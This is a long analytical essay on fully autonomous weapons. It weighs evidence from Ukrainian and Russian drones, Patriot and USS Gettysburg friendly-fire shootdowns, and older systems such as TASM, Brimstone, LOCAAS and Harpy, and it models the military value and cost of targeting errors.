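Ukraine may have tested fully autonomous drones as early as 2024. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test of ten quadcopters with a setting called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar.

The quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km to a section of the front line, then searched for targets and attacked them. They had no radio link and sent back no video. A military unit later flew piloted drones over the area to check the results. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe, Kokhanovskyy counted "a couple of soldiers and one truck" and said Ukraine never used the system more widely.

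The only source for this account is a man in the drone business who says he was not present, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If the account is accurate and one drone hit each of the three targets, the hit rate was 30%. With only ten drones, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the drones could have been worse than a beginner or better than an experienced pilot. The drones that arrived later also could not reliably establish whether the quadcopters had attacked something else by mistake, or whether something else had destroyed the truck.

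An academic drew a firmer conclusion, telling New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop is militarily better, Tom's Hardware reports. Abandoning a weapon after one trial is some evidence that it performed poorly, but the army might have dropped even a successful system, because Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of a drone attack, according to the same article. Officials were discussing with defence companies whether to loosen the rules.

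### A drone without a modem

Russia's V2U drone is the strongest candidate for a fully autonomous weapon in regular use. It carries a 3 kg warhead, a good camera and a small Nvidia computer. Ukrainian intelligence says its software can search for and select targets by itself. By May 2025, Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six.

Early V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained modems, and Ukrainian intelligence found that an operator could take over and fly one by camera. Those found in October and November had no modem or other communication system, according to Bondar, so nobody could have approved a target after they took off.

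The change weakens Bondar's evidence that a group of V2Us chose its targets by itself. Bondar cites a May 24, 2025 report by a Ukrainian radio expert, who writes on Telegram as Serhii Flash, that seven of the drones formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived at cars and people in the market. But V2Us of that period could have a link to an operator, and they might also circle while waiting for the operator to decide.

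The case that the V2U is fully autonomous depends on its software as well as its lack of a modem, because a drone without a link could be flying to programmed coordinates, as cruise missiles have been able to do for decades. Bondar says the software reportedly includes YOLOv5, a widely available program for recognising objects in images. She calls the V2U only "likely" the first fully autonomous system that Russia has used in combat.

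The V2Us may also coordinate without radio. Their wings carry coloured markings, which Bondar infers the drones may use to recognise one another by camera. She also describes formations of six or seven that scatter when air defences hit one drone and then regroup. Her account of these tactics is also best treated as an inference, since it is based on observing the drones rather than examining their code.

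Without a link, a drone cannot help with the last step of the engagement cycle, which is to check the result. The unit that launched a V2U cannot tell whether it hit an empty van or an ammunition truck unless it sends another drone to look. Serhii Flash assumed in 2025 that Russia was using the flights to train its AI, but Calibre Defence noted that this works only if the data get back somehow. A drone with no modem that explodes on arrival returns no data.

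No source gives a hit rate for the V2U. Ukrainian interceptor drones, which don't depend on jamming, have brought some down.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The July 2026 strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia is the best-documented case. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times that the drone hit a wall on its way to a petrol station.

Meduza lists the reasons that Ukrainian experts gave for calling the drone fully autonomous:

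- It had a video camera but no antenna for contact with an operator.
- It flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Similar drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code that showed what kinds of object the drone's makers had trained it to recognise and attack.

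A drone on a programmed route doesn't need an antenna, so the missing antenna is weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account of the investigation, makes this point and puts more weight on the code, which reportedly listed propane tanks among its targets. If the experts read the code correctly, the drone could pick an object for itself, which a programmed route alone would not require.

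Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in showing that Russia uses such weapons and that Western chips make them possible. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators examined the wreckage and interpreted the code. The American reporters saw two drones from the attacks that had failed to explode, and photographed the computers inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. This confirms the hardware but does not independently verify the code, and the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

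Some headlines dropped these reservations. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) states as fact what its text attributes to experts. Bondar was more careful with the press. She called the presence of the Nvidia module the "best evidence" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, but said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up.

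Even if the findings hold up, jamming can't explain why the software needed to choose what to hit. A petrol station doesn't move, and the operators, who had already selected this one, could have selected its propane tanks from a satellite photograph at the same time. There may still have been a practical reason. A drone arriving low and from the side gets a very different view from a satellite's, so software that can recognise propane tanks in general may find them more reliably than software that has to match one old photograph, although this drone missed.

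### What is left for full autonomy

CSIS's figures allow a rough upper limit on what full autonomy could add in the conditions they describe. If 70 to 80 of every hundred guided drones already hit, perfect autonomous drones could add at most 20 to 30 hits per hundred. Many of the current misses must have causes that removing the operator wouldn't fix, such as interceptors, warhead failures, and trackers losing a vehicle when it drives behind a tree.

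If 25 of every hundred drones miss, a third of those misses happen because the link failed too early, and the software succeeds by itself on half of those flights, then full autonomy adds about four hits per hundred drones, compared with at least 50 from terminal guidance.

If heavier jamming cuts the link to 60 of 100 drones before anyone can mark a target, and terminal guidance lets 75% of the other 40 hit, the result is 30 hits. Software that selects targets itself and succeeds with half of the 60 would add another 30, doubling the total. But the commander could send 100 cable-guided drones instead. If 60% of them hit, they would also produce 60 hits, with a human still choosing the targets, provided that the targets are close enough and the unit has enough pilots.

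Most of the gain that requires removing the human therefore comes from a fairly narrow set of attacks. The target must be beyond the reach of a cable, and it must move or appear unexpectedly, so that nobody can choose it before launch. Relays and satellite links must also be unavailable or too expensive. Trucks on a jammed road 100 km behind the front fit this description well, and an army that needs fuel can depend heavily on them. The Hornet campaign is therefore the most relevant evidence available, but it would be much more informative if Ukraine disclosed how many of the trucks an operator had marked.

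Full autonomy also needs better hardware than the simplest terminal guidance, because recognising a truck takes more computing than following a patch of contrast. Adding a $300 computer to a $300 drone would double its price, so the drone would have to hit twice as often to keep the cost per hit the same. It does so in the heavily jammed example, but falls far short when autonomy adds only four hits to 75. The real threshold is somewhat lower, since each launch also uses a warhead and crew time, and it will fall further as small computers get cheaper.

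## How often do autonomous weapons err, and what do errors cost?

The hit rates from Ukraine don't show what happens to the drones that miss. A drone may crash in a field, in which case its owner loses only the drone, or it may dive at the wrong vehicle and kill civilians or the owner's own soldiers. Removing the human decision removes a chance to stop such attacks. The advantage of full autonomy therefore depends on how many more errors a force makes without that check, and on how much harm each error does.

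### Why software picks the wrong target

Recognition software learns from labelled pictures and then scores each new object by how closely it resembles them. If every tank in those pictures stood on grass in daylight, the software may partly have learned to recognise grass. Snow, smoke or an unusual camera angle can then lower the score of a real tank or raise the score of a tractor. The score doesn't show that conditions have changed, so a wrong answer can still score high.

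Hand-written rules can fail in much the same way. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an example from the Patriot air-defence system, which Hawley worked on as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear warheads. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space, where little else flies, but Patriot fights lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle" there because it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

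Enemies also cause errors on purpose, by using decoys or changing how their equipment looks, as Russian crews did when they painted zebra stripes on vehicles. Suppose a field holds 30 tanks and 70 dummies, and the software attacks 90% of the tanks and half of the dummies. It attacks 27 tanks and 35 dummies, so it wastes more than half of the drones. A drone wasted on a dummy harms nobody, but if designers respond to painted tanks by making the software accept looser matches, it will also mistake more tractors for tanks. Deception is harder to plan for than bad weather, because an enemy can find out which tricks work and then use them everywhere.

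Every copy of a program has the same faults. If 1,000 drones each have an independent 1% chance of a wrongful attack, a mission produces about ten wrongful attacks and almost never more than 20. Suppose instead that a single fault makes all 1,000 err together on one mission in 100. The average is still ten per mission, but out of every 100 missions, on average, 99 have no wrongful attacks and one has 1,000. A commander could easily watch 50 missions without an error and learn very little about the fault.

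The US Navy found a widespread fault after one of its cruisers, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American jet in December 2024. A navy officer told reporters that a software problem with the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the cruiser's combat system.

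Americans for Responsible Innovation regards brittleness and vulnerability to deception as design problems rather than operator problems, and wants certification to expose them before the Pentagon awards a contract. Hawley thinks the technology may be the easiest part to fix, and that preparing people to supervise it is harder. The Patriot missile system's two shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003 are evidence for both views.

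### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how it happened.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, partly because of how the aircraft was descending and partly because it did not answer an electronic identification signal. The classification criteria were very broad because programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they fired in self-defence, as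 their rules allowed.

When the ministry says the battery was operating "autonomously", it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew had to relay messages through a neighbouring battery. In the ministry's account, a human was in the loop, since the crew launched the missile.

That human had little information. The battery's crew could not see the wider airspace, and the battery lacked the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time training for false alarms.

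According to the ministry, the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study (Hawley, 2007), puts the time for the same decision at less than ten seconds. Perhaps the two figures start from different moments. The difference matters because the crew could have watched the aircraft turn if they had a minute, but in ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject the label on the screen.

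*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news story, reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's equipment and concluded that the missile crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". The British inquiry agreed that a reply from the aircraft would have prevented the launch, but named seven other contributory factors, including the criteria, the training and the planned flight routes. The British explanation is more convincing, because equipment fails regularly in war and a defence that shoots down any friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter is itself flawed.

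### The F/A-18 and the missile that wasn't there

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target. Hawley reported in 2017 that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready.

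On April 2, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker as it approached the supposed missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

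The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different official account. In Central Command's summary, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. A human would then have been in the loop, whereas Hawley describes a human who was on the loop without realising it. Hawley led the army's work on crew vigilance after the shootdowns, and his account, unlike the summary, explains how operators could have mistaken a jet for something much faster. But he was writing 14 years later, so it isn't quite settled who or what fired.

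The summary shows why a second battery's report may do little to confirm the first. When the second battery also reported a missile, the operators became more confident that the first report was right. If each battery independently produced a false track once in 1,000 times, both would do so at once only one time in a million. But if the same interference reached both radars, or the same software misread the same aircraft, the second report gave almost no further evidence of a missile.

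### Two wrong launches in eleven

According to Hawley's 2007 study, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18%, though with so few engagements the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

The error rate per flight was tiny. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the war. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. Coalition flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so a defence could judge 99.99% of friendly flights correctly and still be wrong in almost a fifth of its launches.

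If there are *F* friendly flights, each with a chance *q* of drawing a launch, and *M* enemy missiles that all draw one, the expected share of launches that are wrong is roughly

*qF*/(*qF* + *M*).

With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, *q* would have to fall to about one in 450,000 for only 1% of launches to be wrong. With 900 missiles and no change to Patriot, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of launches. The board similarly thought Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war.

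So a weapon doesn't have one error rate that a buyer can look up. A few days on a test range would also probably miss an error that happens once in 20,000 flights. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that, testers would need about 60,000 flights without an error.

According to Hawley's 2007 study, operational tests before the war had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers assumed operators would catch these errors, but nobody tested the assumption, and crews never learned about the problem in training.

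The Air Force responded to the second shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Getting that permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. Patriot did not fire again in that war, and luckily Iraq launched nothing more for it to shoot at.

The lasting changes were less drastic. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The army added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching trainees to question how the system had classified a target. But Hawley's 2007 study described simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, as still "all-too-frequent" during a test of new software a few years after the war. Ten years later Hawley still considered the training too short. He argued that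 an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

If Hawley is right, the gap between force B and force C can be much smaller than their rules suggest. A person who approves whatever the screen shows adds delay but removes few errors.

### How often people get it wrong

People also shoot at the wrong targets when they decide for themselves. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) describes an attack he authorised in August 2009 while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. His men had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. His men fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

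Like the Patriot operators, Ramos had several reports that agreed but were wrong. His views are an argument for force B. He thinks AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting it decide in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb.

He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude and over the open ocean, where there is less clutter. This is partly reasonable, since missile defence doesn't require interpreting a child's behaviour. But both Patriot shootdowns happened in the air, and the best-documented recent error happened in the air over the sea.

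Shortly before 2 a.m. on December 22, 2024, USS Gettysburg was helping to defend an American carrier group in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. The ship's crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for enemy missiles, and the captain decided to fire. One missile destroyed the first jet, whose two crew members ejected in time. Another passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The War Zone reports that the navy's investigators blamed the captain for firing, which they called "neither responsible nor prudent".

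The causes were much the same as in 2003. The ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was faulty, and the people on watch did not know. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the data link between ships and aircraft was down for about three hours that evening, and that people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group.

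People could not stop the error in time either. After somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer on watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. That is far too slow for a human on the loop who is supposed to stop a missile in flight.

Autonomous software would have done better than the captain only if it had used better evidence than he did. A rule that let it fire only at fast objects just above the water might well have spared the two jets, which were slowing down to land. But under a rule that relied on the ship's mistaken identification, it would have fired just as the captain did.

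A more recent case can't yet be used as evidence for either side. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members survived. Central Command's announcement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". That could describe another Patriot accident, but people familiar with the matter suspect at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. If they are right, a pilot probably made the error.

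The Defense Science Board lists three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in 2003. In one, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. People also approved the strike on the school in Minab. These cases show that perfection is the wrong standard for a machine, but they don't give a human error rate, because nobody has published how many attacks people got right in similar conditions.

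### Has recognition software caught up?

Military Times' figure of roughly 60% for Maven's accuracy is a poor measure of danger, because it combines missed targets with false ones. If a program were shown 50 pictures of tanks and 50 of tractors, it would be 60% accurate if it missed 40 tanks and never mislabeled a tractor, or if it found every tank but labeled 40 tractors as tanks. A weapon that made the first kind of error would be ineffective, but one that made the second could attack farmers.

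Errors also depend on the mix of objects, as they did for Patriot. In a district with ten tanks and 1,000 tractors, a program that recognises 90% of tanks and mislabels only 1% of tractors as tanks would pick out nine tanks and ten tractors, even though it would look excellent on those 100 pictures.

Recognition software has very probably improved since Maven's early years, and on clear pictures it may now match or beat people. But no public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give soldiers and software the same battlefield images and count both kinds of error. The Air Force experiments in which software did better than people tested planning rather than recognition.

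Reports from combat describe individual attacks but not how many others went as intended. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records attacks by Russia's V2U drone on groups of people, including at markets. The entry adds little independent evidence because AI generated its text from Ukrainian news stories, several of which cite Serhii Flash, the radio expert behind the earlier report from Velykyi Burluk.

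It's also unclear whether those attacks were errors. If Russian forces set the drones to attack people, the software worked. The same uncertainty applies to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which the operators had apparently chosen themselves. Counting a weapon's errors requires knowing what its users wanted it to hit, and armies rarely publish that.

So the gap may have closed for recognising a vehicle in a good picture. It is not publicly known whether it has closed for choosing a target in combat, amid smoke, decoys and civilians.

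### A formula for net value

To compare a faster force with a more careful one, one can subtract the cost of its errors from the value of its hits:

net value = *n*(*hV* − *fC*).

Here *n* is the number of attacks, *h* is the share that hit a proper target, and *f* is the share that wrongfully hit something else. *V* is the value of a proper hit and *C* is the cost of a wrongful one. In the formula for ships, *h* meant the decision time.

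Suppose 60% of attacks hit a proper target, each such hit adds 1 to a force's net value, and each wrongful attack subtracts 20. A force that makes ten attacks with a 1% error rate has a net value of 10 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 4. A force that makes twenty attacks in the same time with a 2% error rate has the same net value, 20 × (0.6 − 0.4), because doubling the error rate cancels the benefit of doubling the speed.

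More speed does not help much. A force that attacks ten times as often as the slower one gains the same net value if its error rate is 2.8%. At 3%, every attack has a net value of zero, and above that the force does itself more harm the faster it attacks.

The result depends heavily on *C*, the penalty for a wrongful attack. If *C* is 5, the slower force scores 5.5 and the faster one 10, so speed is worth nearly as much as it would be without errors. If *C* is 50, the slower force scores 1 and the faster one −8. Two governments with identical weapons could therefore reach opposite conclusions about full autonomy, without either making a mistake, if they assign different values to *C*.

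The same formula gives the value of human review. Suppose software alone hits proper targets in 60% of its attacks and errs in 2%. A reviewer stops half of the wrongful attacks but also mistakenly rejects one proper target in twenty, so proper hits fall to 57% and errors to 1%. If one error cancels the value of 20 proper hits, the reviewer raises the average value of each attack the software proposes from 0.20 to 0.37. Force C would have to attack 1.85 times as often to make up for losing this reviewer. Losing a reviewer who approves everything would not require any additional attacks.

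Errors can most easily cancel the gains from full autonomy when those gains are small. In the earlier comparison of three imaginary forces, force C scored 75 hits per hundred drones and force B scored 70. If one wrongful attack cancels the value of 20 hits, force C loses its advantage with just one extra wrongful attack per 400 drones. Under very heavy jamming, where full autonomy might add 30 hits per hundred drones, it would take six extra wrongful attacks per 400 drones to cancel the gain. A force can therefore best tolerate a higher error rate in attacks beyond any operator's reach, provided that few civilians are nearby.

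In 2003, Patriot stopped nine ballistic missiles and shot down two aircraft by mistake, killing three airmen. If *V* is the value of stopping a missile and *C* is the harm done by mistakenly shooting down an aircraft, the net benefit was 9*V* − 2*C*, which is positive if *C* is less than 4.5 times *V*. That condition is easy to accept if the missiles would have hit crowded barracks, but if they would have landed in the desert, the losses far outweighed the benefit.

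### What an error costs

*C* includes the people killed and the equipment destroyed, and it varies widely between errors. Hitting a burnt-out wreck wastes a drone, while hitting a bus full of civilians may lose a government the support of an ally. Any single value of *C* is therefore an average. The average understates the harm from a software fault shared by many weapons, because a government that could survive ten scattered errors might not survive 1,000 in one afternoon.

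*C* also includes the value of what a force can no longer do after an error. When the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire, *C* included every missile that Patriot might then have failed to stop. If a weapon would have made another 100 attacks worth 0.4 each, an error that takes it out of service adds 40, twice the value of *C* in the main example, to the direct damage.

States set *C* differently partly because they face different dangers. Hawley notes that Safeguard's users would have accepted almost any error because they expected to switch it on in a nuclear war. A country under invasion may accept more errors than one fighting far from home. Shooting at everything that flies also carries a much higher risk of friendly fire for a coalition with 41,000 flights in the air than for a state whose own aircraft stay on the ground.

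Politics probably accounts for much of the rest. A government that has to answer to courts, reporters and allies faces consequences for wrongful attacks that another government could deny. A government that deliberately terrorises civilians may lose nothing by hitting them by accident, which would make a fast, error-prone weapon more useful to it than to its enemy.

The formula is useful for describing what states give up when they make errors, but not for deciding what a state may do. In the formula, a large enough *V* can outweigh any number of civilian deaths, whereas the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military gain. Some people will object to giving civilian lives any finite value, but refusing to do so would also rule out weapons under human control, since people kill civilians by mistake too.

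A machine's error may also do a force more harm than the same error by a person. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the navy could replace the captain. But a fault in a program casts doubt on every copy of it, so the natural response is to restrict them all, as the Air Force did with Patriot.

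## Why have commanders held autonomous weapons back?

The US Air Force restricted Patriot after it killed three airmen. Commanders have also held weapons back before any such accident, or never fielded them. If they did so because the weapons hit too few of the right targets, their restraint suggests that full autonomy adds little, but the weapons may still have been valuable if only a law or a political order stopped them. The histories of four weapons built to find their own targets help separate these explanations.

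### A missile that had to search for its ship

In the 1980s the US Navy had the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), a long-range cruise missile with a conventional warhead. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog article that draws mostly on the naval historian Norman Friedman, explains that the navy wanted to hit ships at least 250 nautical miles away. However, no sensor on the launching ship could find a target at that distance or update the missile in flight. The Soviet navy solved this problem by using aircraft to spot targets and send updates to its missiles, but American submarine doctrine ruled that out because it emphasised stealth.

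TASM therefore had to search for its target. According to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, it flew towards the target's expected position and then weaved, listening for enemy radars and using its own radar to lock on. The crew launched it at a particular ship, but nobody checked which ship it had found. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists it among the few weapons with a human out of the loop.

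The Tomahawk flies at about three-quarters of the speed of sound, so it needs about half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. The navy's surveillance network usually delivered positions less than an hour old. If a report was an hour old at launch, a ship making 30 knots could be up to 45 nautical miles from the reported position when the missile arrived, anywhere in an area roughly the size of Wales. With the delays of several hours typical in the early 1970s, the area would have been many times larger.

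In one simulation in the 1980s, the navy fired 139 of these missiles. Only 17 of them, or 12%, hit the intended ship, while the navy had wanted 90%. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 evidently hit nothing.

Naval Gazing considers this a decent performance, since half of the missiles hit some enemy ship. Whether it was good enough depends on how bad it is to hit a neutral ship. With 70 useful hits and eight wrongful ones, the missiles do more good than harm as long as a wrongful hit does less than about nine times as much harm as a useful hit does good. An admiral might have accepted that in an all-out war with the Soviet Union. If only hits on the intended ship count as useful, the limit falls from about nine times to about two.

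The navy withdrew TASM in the 1990s. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes its short life to the fleet's inability at the time to identify and target ships several hundred miles away. The end of the Cold War also removed the main enemy, and the navy converted the missiles to attack targets on land. Some people had defended TASM because Soviet captains would have had to fear an attack at any moment, but that argument carried little weight once the Soviet fleet was no longer a threat. Law and cost play no part in these accounts.

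TASM lacked good target information, which is useful to people as well as missiles. The surveillance system that the navy had developed for TASM proved more useful than the missile itself. During the 1991 Gulf War, it guided ships and aircraft to suspicious vessels, so crews had far fewer vessels to stop and search. A later land-attack version of Tomahawk has a communications link that lets people give it a new target in flight.

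Submariners had learned much earlier to find a target before firing. In the Second World War, the German Zaunkönig torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz point out that crews did not fire it into open sea to hunt for ships, because that would have wasted a torpedo. They found a ship, aimed at it, and let the torpedo correct their aim. No law was needed to make crews do this, because the torpedo was more effective when a person had found the target.

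### Brimstone and the school bus

Britain's Brimstone missile entered service with the Royal Air Force on March 31, 2005, according to CSIS. It was designed to attack massed formations of enemy armoured vehicles. A pilot could fire several at once, and each would use its own radar to home in on a vehicle without further help.

By then Britain was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan rather than armoured formations. According to Defense Media Network, a school bus full of children looked much the same to Brimstone's radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. The rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact, so pilots could not use a fire-and-forget missile.

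In 2007 the air force urgently requested a second seeker, one that follows a laser. Someone points a laser at the target, and the missile flies towards the reflected light. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that this would put a person in the loop and reduce the risk of targeting errors and civilian harm. The head of the air force, Sir Glenn Torpy, said it would "provide more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". The modified missile entered service in 2008.

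Adding a human operator made the Brimstone missile usable in wars where its original form was nearly useless. Britain used the new version in Afghanistan and Libya and then had to buy more. *New £14 million contract boosts Brimstone missile stocks* (2013), a government announcement, says that pilots could now hit "fleeting targets" with it.

The rules of engagement seem to have held the missile back, since FlightGlobal calls its original radar seeker "incompatible with the rules of engagement". This legal problem was closely connected to poor target information, which was also a military problem. Suppose one vehicle in 20 on an Afghan road carried insurgents. If a missile could not tell these vehicles from the rest, 19 of every 20 attacks would hit the wrong one, so even a commander who ignored the rules would have wasted most of his missiles.

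The air force added a human-guided mode but kept the original one. The *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) from MBDA, the missile's manufacturer, lists three modes. One uses only the laser, and another combines laser and radar against fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. The third is the original fire-and-forget mode, for attacking several targets at once. It might be the best of the three against a column of tanks in an empty desert, because nobody has to keep a laser on each tank.

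The rejection of fire-and-forget weapons in Afghanistan therefore doesn't show that they would be rejected in every war. It is also imperfect evidence about full autonomy, because a pilot who fires at a column he has already identified has arguably chosen the target group, much as a brigade does when it sends drones against a particular tank formation.

### A cancelled hunter of tanks

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small American munition that Lockheed Martin designed to search a wide area for vehicles. It scanned the ground with laser radar, and its software compared what it found with known targets. The Air Force planned to spend no more than $30,000 on each, not counting the dispenser that would release it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

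In an early test, Lockheed's unpowered prototype picked out a Scud ballistic missile launcher from an array of tanks and would have scored a direct hit if it had carried a warhead, the company said in an article by Graham Warwick. In March 2003, a powered version found and destroyed a target by itself, according to the reference page *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*.

Lockheed then added a two-way satellite link so that an operator could intervene. Attacks without this option were undesirable in many tactical situations, according to the same page. LOCAAS was at one point the Air Force's top priority in weapons development, but its future could still depend on adding a person to the loop, as Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported. In a test with an operator, LOCAAS flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes while searching for and reporting targets, according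 to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Lockheed counted five successful flights, only one of them with a live warhead. Even if no flight failed, five out of five is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%. Targets lined up on a test range are also much easier to identify than targets on a road among lorries, tractors and burnt-out tanks.

The United States never deployed LOCAAS. Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records the cancellation without giving a reason, and no official explanation seems to be public. The satellite link is good evidence that potential users distrusted a weapon they could not call back, but it doesn't prove that distrust led to the cancellation. A satellite link costs money, which matters for a weapon with a $30,000 limit, and the Air Force may have preferred to buy something else.

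### Why Harpy had an easier job

Israel fielded and exported Harpy, a drone that hunts radars by itself. Harpy can circle for up to nine hours and attack without supervision, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz could find no other operational weapon that loitered over an area and chose its own targets.

Harpy's makers avoided much of the recognition problem by choosing radars as the target. A working radar sends out pulses, and their frequency and pattern vary by model. A receiver can compare these with stored examples instead of interpreting a picture. Darkness, camouflage paint and summer grass have little effect on the signal.

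Few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar. In the earlier example of ten tanks among 1,000 tractors, software that mislabelled 1% of the tractors picked out more tractors than tanks. A weapon that detects air-defence radars by their signals can exclude all the tractors, because they don't emit any.

Hunting radars also involves a lot of waiting, because a crew may transmit for only a minute, at an unpredictable time, far behind the front. A human operator would have to watch for hours over a link that might fail. Harpy can be useful even without hitting anything, because a crew that keeps its radar off for fear of attack can't use it to guide missiles at aircraft.

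Some errors are still possible, because an enemy can set up cheap transmitters as decoys and a friendly battery may use the same model of radar. The signal is also the same whether the radar is beside a hospital or in a field, so it can't be used to tell who is nearby.

TASM also searched for radar signals, but it had to find one particular ship. Some reports claim that its receiver could recognise only a type of radar carried by two Soviet helicopter carriers. Harpy can attack any enemy radar of the right type, including one its operators did not expect.

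Other countries have also developed weapons to attack radars. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* groups Taiwan's Chien Hsiang with Harpy as an anti-radiation system. But an easy target does not guarantee that commanders will want the weapon. The United States developed a loitering anti-radar weapon, Tacit Rainbow, but never deployed it.

### What officers say and what they do

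Paul Scharre, Horowitz's co-author, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is a "strong belief" in the US military that humans should stay in the loop, even though official policy does not require it. He attributes this to a healthy awareness that AI sometimes gets things wrong. His access makes his impression valuable, but it comes from conversations and doesn't show how many officers agree or which weapons they had in mind.

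Scharre also says that air defences have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, but that forces have not widely used them in conflicts. This is more informative than opinions, because crews could choose whether to use the modes. It does not prove that the modes were worth little, however, because most crews have never faced the kind of barrage the modes were designed for.

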